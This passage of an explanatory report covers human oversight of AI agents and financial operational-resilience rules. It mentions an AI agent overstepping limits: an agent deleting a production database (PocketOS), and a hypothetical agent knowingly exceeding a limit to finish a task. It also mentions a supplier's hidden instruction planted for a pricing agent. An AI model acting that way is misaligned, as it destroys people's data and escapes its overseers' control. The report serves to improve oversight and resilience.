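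The choice of label also affects the statistics. Bainbridge observed that people who collected data on designers' errors were reluctant to publish, partly because others might dispute where an error came from. Amazon attributes the December interruption, for example, to a user, while a machine-made classification in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) lists AI as the main cause. A count of failures by cause would therefore depend on which source was used.

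### Blameless review

In a blameless review, the people involved in a failure describe what they did and why, on the understanding that nobody will punish them for an honest mistake. The review then leads to changes in the system. The main reason for this approach is practical. If the shop's manager sacks the employee who approved the surname rule, the next employee who approves something without reading it will keep quiet, and the manager will never learn that the prompt showed a command nobody in the shop understood.

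Amazon has its own review process, Correction of Error, which it says it uses whether or not customers were affected. Last Week in AWS, a commentary site, says Amazon is usually excellent at taking responsibility for its failures, but became defensive and blamed the engineer once AI was involved. The commentary is polemical, and a public statement doesn't show how Amazon treated the engineer internally. Still, an engineer who reads "user error" in the company's press statement may be less frank in the next review.

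Blameless review conflicts with the wish to hold somebody accountable. A customer who has lost data reasonably wants someone to answer for it. A promise of no punishment also can't cover an engineer who deletes a database out of spite or keeps skipping a required review after several warnings, because neither is an honest mistake. Somebody has to decide which mistakes are honest, and staff will speak freely only if they trust that person to decide fairly.

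Accountability can also apply to the organisation. The SEC penalised Knight Capital for its missing controls and did not penalise the technician who missed one server. Similarly, AWS can answer to its customers for the role and the lack of a second approval while the engineer speaks openly in the review. Organisational accountability matters more with agents, because a company can't discipline a model, and the nearest person may take the blame for a decision made too fast for anyone to check.

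### What to ask a person, and what to show

A person's attention is best kept for the few decisions that technical limits can't settle. For the shop, these are irreversible actions (such as emailing every customer), unusually large changes, requests for wider access, and the choice of any rule that the agent will apply thousands of times. Routine, reversible actions inside the agent's limits don't need approval. When Wu and colleagues surveyed developers about what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers were requests for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

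The request should show what the action will do, since a reviewer can't judge a command without knowing its effect. Most agent products show a single line of code, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). For the shop's clean-up, a better request would read: "Delete 1,500 of 20,000 customers from the live shop. 900 of them bought something this year. Staff can restore them for 24 hours." The manager needs no technical knowledge to see that something is wrong. Bainbridge gave similar advice about automatic checks. She wanted most of them to apply to the effects of actions, because people can reach the same effect in different ways.

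*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also recommends showing whether an action can be undone. Two deletions may look identical in an approval prompt even though one sends the item to a recycle bin and the other is permanent. The approval request should also state the original task, so the reviewer can see whether the action is part of it.

According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), the information a reviewer needs may lie outside the action itself. For example, sending a spreadsheet to a supplier looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the agent copied customers' addresses into it an hour earlier. The approval request would therefore need to list the steps that led to the action.

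These facts should come from the database or another system outside the agent. If the agent has mistaken production for staging, its summary will list the environment as staging, and the reviewer will approve a deletion in production. The manager also needs enough time to read the request, and must be free to refuse it without explaining the delay to someone who wants the job finished.

The shop can test whether its reviewers are paying attention by occasionally inserting a harmful request that can't run, as in Anthropic's experiment. Bainbridge warned against artificially making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The manager should therefore tell staff in advance that some requests are tests, and soon afterwards tell them which ones were. If employees catch only three of 20 test requests, the shop should send them fewer and clearer requests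 before blaming them for missing the other 17.

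## What do the rules on operational resilience require?

Most of the measures described so far are voluntary. In the UK and the EU, however, banks and payment firms must adopt some of them, because regulators require operational resilience, the ability to keep important services running through disruption from any cause. The rules focus on whether those services continue, so an AI agent's mistake matters as much as an intruder's attack.

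### Definitions that leave out the cause

The Basel Committee, which sets common standards for bank supervisors around the world, issued its principles in March 2021, intended to make banks better able to withstand, adapt to and recover from severe events (Basel Committee, 2021). The current version, *Operational resilience* (Basel Committee, 2026), defines operational resilience as "the ability of a bank to deliver critical operations through disruption". Under it, banks should assume that disruptions will happen and decide how much disruption they would accept "from any type of operational risk". The last of the seven principles covers both cyber security and the resilience of computer systems in general.

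The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, is more explicit. A firm must name its important business services and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the maximum tolerable disruption to that service. In doing so, firms "should not consider the cause or probability of disruption". They had until 31 March 2025 to ensure they could stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. According to JD Supra's *New operational resilience requirements and guidance for UK financial services firms*, the UK rules also cover payment firms.

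The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554*, has applied to financial firms since 17 January 2025. It covers only disruption that involves information technology, but within that field it is just as broad. EUR-Lex's official summary, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*, refers to "any disruption or threat".

### Setting an impact tolerance

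Suppose the clothing shop's bank handles payments for small businesses, and an agent checks every payment before the bank sends it. The payment service is an important business service because customers use it directly. No payment can leave without the agent's check, so the bank has to include the agent when it maps and tests the service, even though the agent isn't a service in its own right. The PRA gives a similar example, in which a trade can't go ahead until the risk department has cleared it.

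The bank then imagines that payments have stopped and asks when this would start to endanger the bank itself. The figures here are invented.

| Payments stopped for | On an ordinary day | On payday |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | Some suppliers wait until evening | Wages arrive late |
| 12 hours | Customers complain | Thousands of people go unpaid, and large customers start moving their money elsewhere |
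| 24 hours | Large customers start moving their money elsewhere | The bank struggles to pay out withdrawals |

A tolerance has to hold at peak times, so the bank uses the payday column. On payday the danger begins at 12 hours, so the bank sets its tolerance at 10 hours. It could add a second measure, such as the number of delayed payments, but it can't set a longer tolerance on the grounds that it thinks the agent is reliable.

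Next, the bank tests itself against a scenario. The agent, which can also correct customers' saved payee account numbers, starts applying a wrong rule, and nobody notices for an hour. The bank stops all payments and restores the account numbers in two hours. Staff then have to check 24,000 payments at 2,000 an hour, which takes another 12 hours. The total is 15 hours, so the bank fails its own test. If the agent had its own credential, staff could see from the database log which account numbers it had changed. They might then have to check only the 4,000 payments that used those numbers, and the total would fall to five hours.

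The first hour counts even though payments were still going out, because the PRA treats a service with unreliable data as outside its tolerance. The PRA also accepts that stopping a service can do less harm than continuing it with bad data, and doesn't want a bank to restart too soon just to meet the 10-hour limit.

The bank may need a second tolerance for the Financial Conduct Authority, which protects consumers. In one of the PRA's examples, customers suffer after six hours of disruption and the firm itself is at risk after eight. The firm can work to the shorter limit if it shows that doing so also meets the longer one. These requirements would still apply if the bank bought the agent from a supplier, because the bank remains responsible for the whole service.

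### DORA's safeguards

DORA is more specific about how a firm should protect itself. It lists poor administration and human error among the risks to data, and several of its duties correspond to safeguards missing in earlier cases. None of the organisations in the table was subject to DORA at the time.

| Earlier failure | What DORA requires of a financial firm |
|---|---|
| PocketOS's token for web addresses could delete a database | Limit access to what approved work requires |
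| Nobody checked the installation on Knight Capital's eighth server | Record, test, approve and verify every change to a system |
| PocketOS's backups disappeared with its data | Restore backups on systems separate from the original |
| Wu's backup failed unnoticed for 60 days | Test backups and recovery periodically |

The third duty covers only the systems on which a firm restores its data, so a firm could meet it with a separate system even if its agent could still delete the backup copies. To protect against cyberattacks, the Basel Committee suggests offline backups on media that nobody can alter, which would protect equally well against an agent.

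DORA's testing rules emphasise attacks. All but the smallest firms must include cyber-attacks and switches to backup systems in their recovery tests, and DORA also provides for tests that imitate real intruders' methods. No comparable clause requires firms to test what happens when a trusted program deletes the wrong thing. A firm that tests only the scenarios DORA names could therefore miss a failure like the one at PocketOS, as could a team that built its tests from OWASP's examples.

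### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers mistakes and attacks in separate paragraphs of one article, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*. Paragraph 4 requires a high-risk AI system to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" within it or its surroundings, particularly those arising from its interaction with people or other systems. Paragraph 5 requires it to be resilient against "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities.

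If the shop's pricing agent were a high-risk system, paragraph 4 would cover its confusion of dollars and cents, and paragraph 5 would cover the supplier's hidden instruction. An agent that knowingly exceeds a limit to finish its task is harder to place under either paragraph. Paragraph 5 doesn't apply because no third party is involved, and paragraph 4 applies only if exceeding the limit counts as an error or an inconsistency.

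Paragraph 5 is also more detailed than paragraph 4. It names particular attacks, such as corrupting the data from which a model learns, and calls for measures to prevent, detect and respond to them where appropriate. For ordinary errors, paragraph 4 requires "technical and organisational measures" without naming any, and mentions backup or fail-safe plans as an option. It also leaves unclear what has to withstand the error. PocketOS's agent kept working after its mistake destroyed the database, and a developer could argue that only the AI system itself has to be resilient. The mention of fail-safe plans suggests a broader reading, since such plans are meant to make a failure harmless.

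None of these duties apply to high-risk systems yet. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The National Law Review gives the new date as 2 December 2027 and says the stand-alone category includes AI used for credit assessment, employment and critical infrastructure. The duties will apply to systems built into regulated products in 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

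Even then, Article 15 probably wouldn't cover most of the agents in this report. An agent that decides who gets a loan is likely to be high-risk, but a coding agent or one that tidies a customer list is not. A system can also be high-risk as a "safety component" of a product, but under the 2026 amendment, a system intended only for automation, convenience or efficiency doesn't count as one.

### Who has to report a deleted database?

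Suppose an EU payment company has 40,000 customers, all in one country. An AI agent working on a minor task in staging deletes the production customer database, as happened at PocketOS, and the company needs 30 hours to restore it.

Under DORA, an incident is an event that the firm did not plan, that compromises the security of its systems, and that harms its data or services. DORA takes its definition of security from NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, which defines it as the ability to resist any event that may harm data or services. An incident need not be malicious, since DORA separately defines a cyber-attack as a malicious incident. The deletion is therefore an incident, and the company must at least record it.

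The company must report the deletion only if the incident is "major". *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the criteria. To count as major, a non-malicious incident must affect a critical service and meet at least two of six thresholds. The table applies the thresholds to the 30-hour loss, and to the same deletion if the company could undo it in 20 minutes.

| Threshold, shortened | Restored after 30 hours | Restored after 20 minutes |
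|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000 | Met | Probably met |
| Press coverage, repeated complaints or similar damage to reputation | Probably met | Probably not |
| Longer than 24 hours, or a critical service down for over 2 hours | Met | Not met |
| Effects in at least two EU countries | Not met | Not met |
| Data loss that harms the firm's business aims or its compliance | Met | Probably not |
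| Costs above €100,000 | Perhaps | Probably not |

The company would have to report the long outage but probably not the short one. An intruder is treated more strictly. If somebody maliciously gets into a critical system and could cause a loss of data, the incident is always major, even if the intruder leaves without touching anything. There are good reasons for this, since an intruder may still be inside or may attack other firms. But it means that supervisors hear about harmless break-ins and not about an agent's near misses, which adds to the shortage of data on how often agents fail. (Two smaller incidents within six months can count together as a major one if they have the same apparent cause and jointly meet the criteria.)

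Silent damage is harder to classify. The European Commission counts data as unavailable regardless of who caused it, but it counts a loss of integrity only if the modification was "non-authorised". An agent that writes wrong account numbers with a valid credential has arguably made an authorised change. The definition of security by Avižienis and colleagues has the same gap. Such an incident could still count as major because of the number of payments affected or the cost.

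The company would then have to choose a cause from the form in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025). The options are malicious actions, process failure, system failure, human error and external events, none of which is specific to AI. The company could select human error because an employee stored a powerful token in a file, process failure because nobody managed access properly, or several causes at once. It also has to describe the sequence of events in its own words, so a supervisor would probably learn about the agent from the description. But the supervisor couldn't use the categories to count agent failures.

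EU data protection law may matter too, and unlike DORA it applies to ordinary shops. It treats accidental loss of personal data as a breach, which a company generally has to report unless it is unlikely to put people's rights at risk.

American laws on advanced AI would not help much here. California's SB 53 applies to developers of the largest models, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains, so it wouldn't cover a payment company. The developer of the agent's model would have nothing to report either. Reportable "critical safety incidents" include a loss of control that kills or injures somebody and harm from a "catastrophic risk", according to the California State Assembly. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* puts the threshold for catastrophic risk at 50 people killed or injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Even Knight Capital's loss was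 less than half that. When an incident qualifies, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says large developers have 15 days to report it, or less if people are in imminent danger.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies to large AI developers. It will require them to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The payment company would again have no duty to report, and the loss of a database that its owner restored the next day seems very unlikely to qualify as such an incident.

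### Do the rules mention agents?

The main texts on operational resilience don't mention AI agents. The Basel Committee's chapter is dated 1 January 2026, but its wording concerns technology in general. The chapter is also a guideline, and although the Committee checks whether its members apply its standards in full, as they have agreed to do, it doesn't check whether they apply its guidelines.

The UK rules and DORA are binding, and they apply to agents because they apply to whatever a service depends on. A bank can't excuse an outage by pointing out that no rule mentions agents. The PRA accepts that rapid technological change may be a reason for a firm to miss its tolerance for a while, but a bank that chose to install an agent in its payment service would find that argument hard to make.

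### Objections and replies

Firms can comply on paper without being resilient, because they choose their own tolerances and test scenarios. A bank that sets its tolerance at 20 hours instead of 10 will pass more tests. *Basel sets out its stall on operational resilience*, a Risk.net report on the draft Basel principles, called them vague about how to measure compliance. The PRA addresses this weakness by requiring firms to justify their tolerances in writing, get their boards to approve them, and test scenarios in which they expect to fail. These duties make a lenient tolerance harder to defend, but they depend on supervisors who know enough about AI agents to challenge the scenarios.

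A related weakness is that an impact tolerance covers only one disruption at a time. If an agent stopped the bank's payments for nine hours every month, the bank would never exceed its 10-hour limit. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational resilience* (2021) expects firms to learn from incidents and near misses, which should help. But the tolerance doesn't measure how often disruptions happen, so the bank would have to track that separately.

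Firms also face overlapping rules. A firm could have to report one deletion to a financial supervisor, a data protection authority and a cybersecurity agency, and DORA's form has a field for listing the other authorities informed. The European Union reduced the overlap by making DORA the specialised law for financial firms that NIS2 would otherwise cover. Some duplication seems justified because the authorities protect different people, but a small team may have to fill in forms while it is still trying to restore the data.

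The last objection is that the rules miss many of the organisations most likely to lose data this way. DORA exempts some small insurance brokers and pension schemes, and relaxes several duties for firms with fewer than ten employees and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets. A firm that small doesn't have to do a formal risk assessment before a major change, such as giving an agent access to its database. The usual reply is that rules should be proportionate to the harm a firm's failure could do. Even firms under DORA's simplified regime must keep backups and test them.

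PocketOS and the clothing shop are not financial firms, so these rules do not apply to them. The rules will affect some software suppliers indirectly, when a bank asks them to prove they can recover. The shop can still use the method by working out how long it could trade without its customer list in the week before Christmas, then timing how long an employee takes to restore it.
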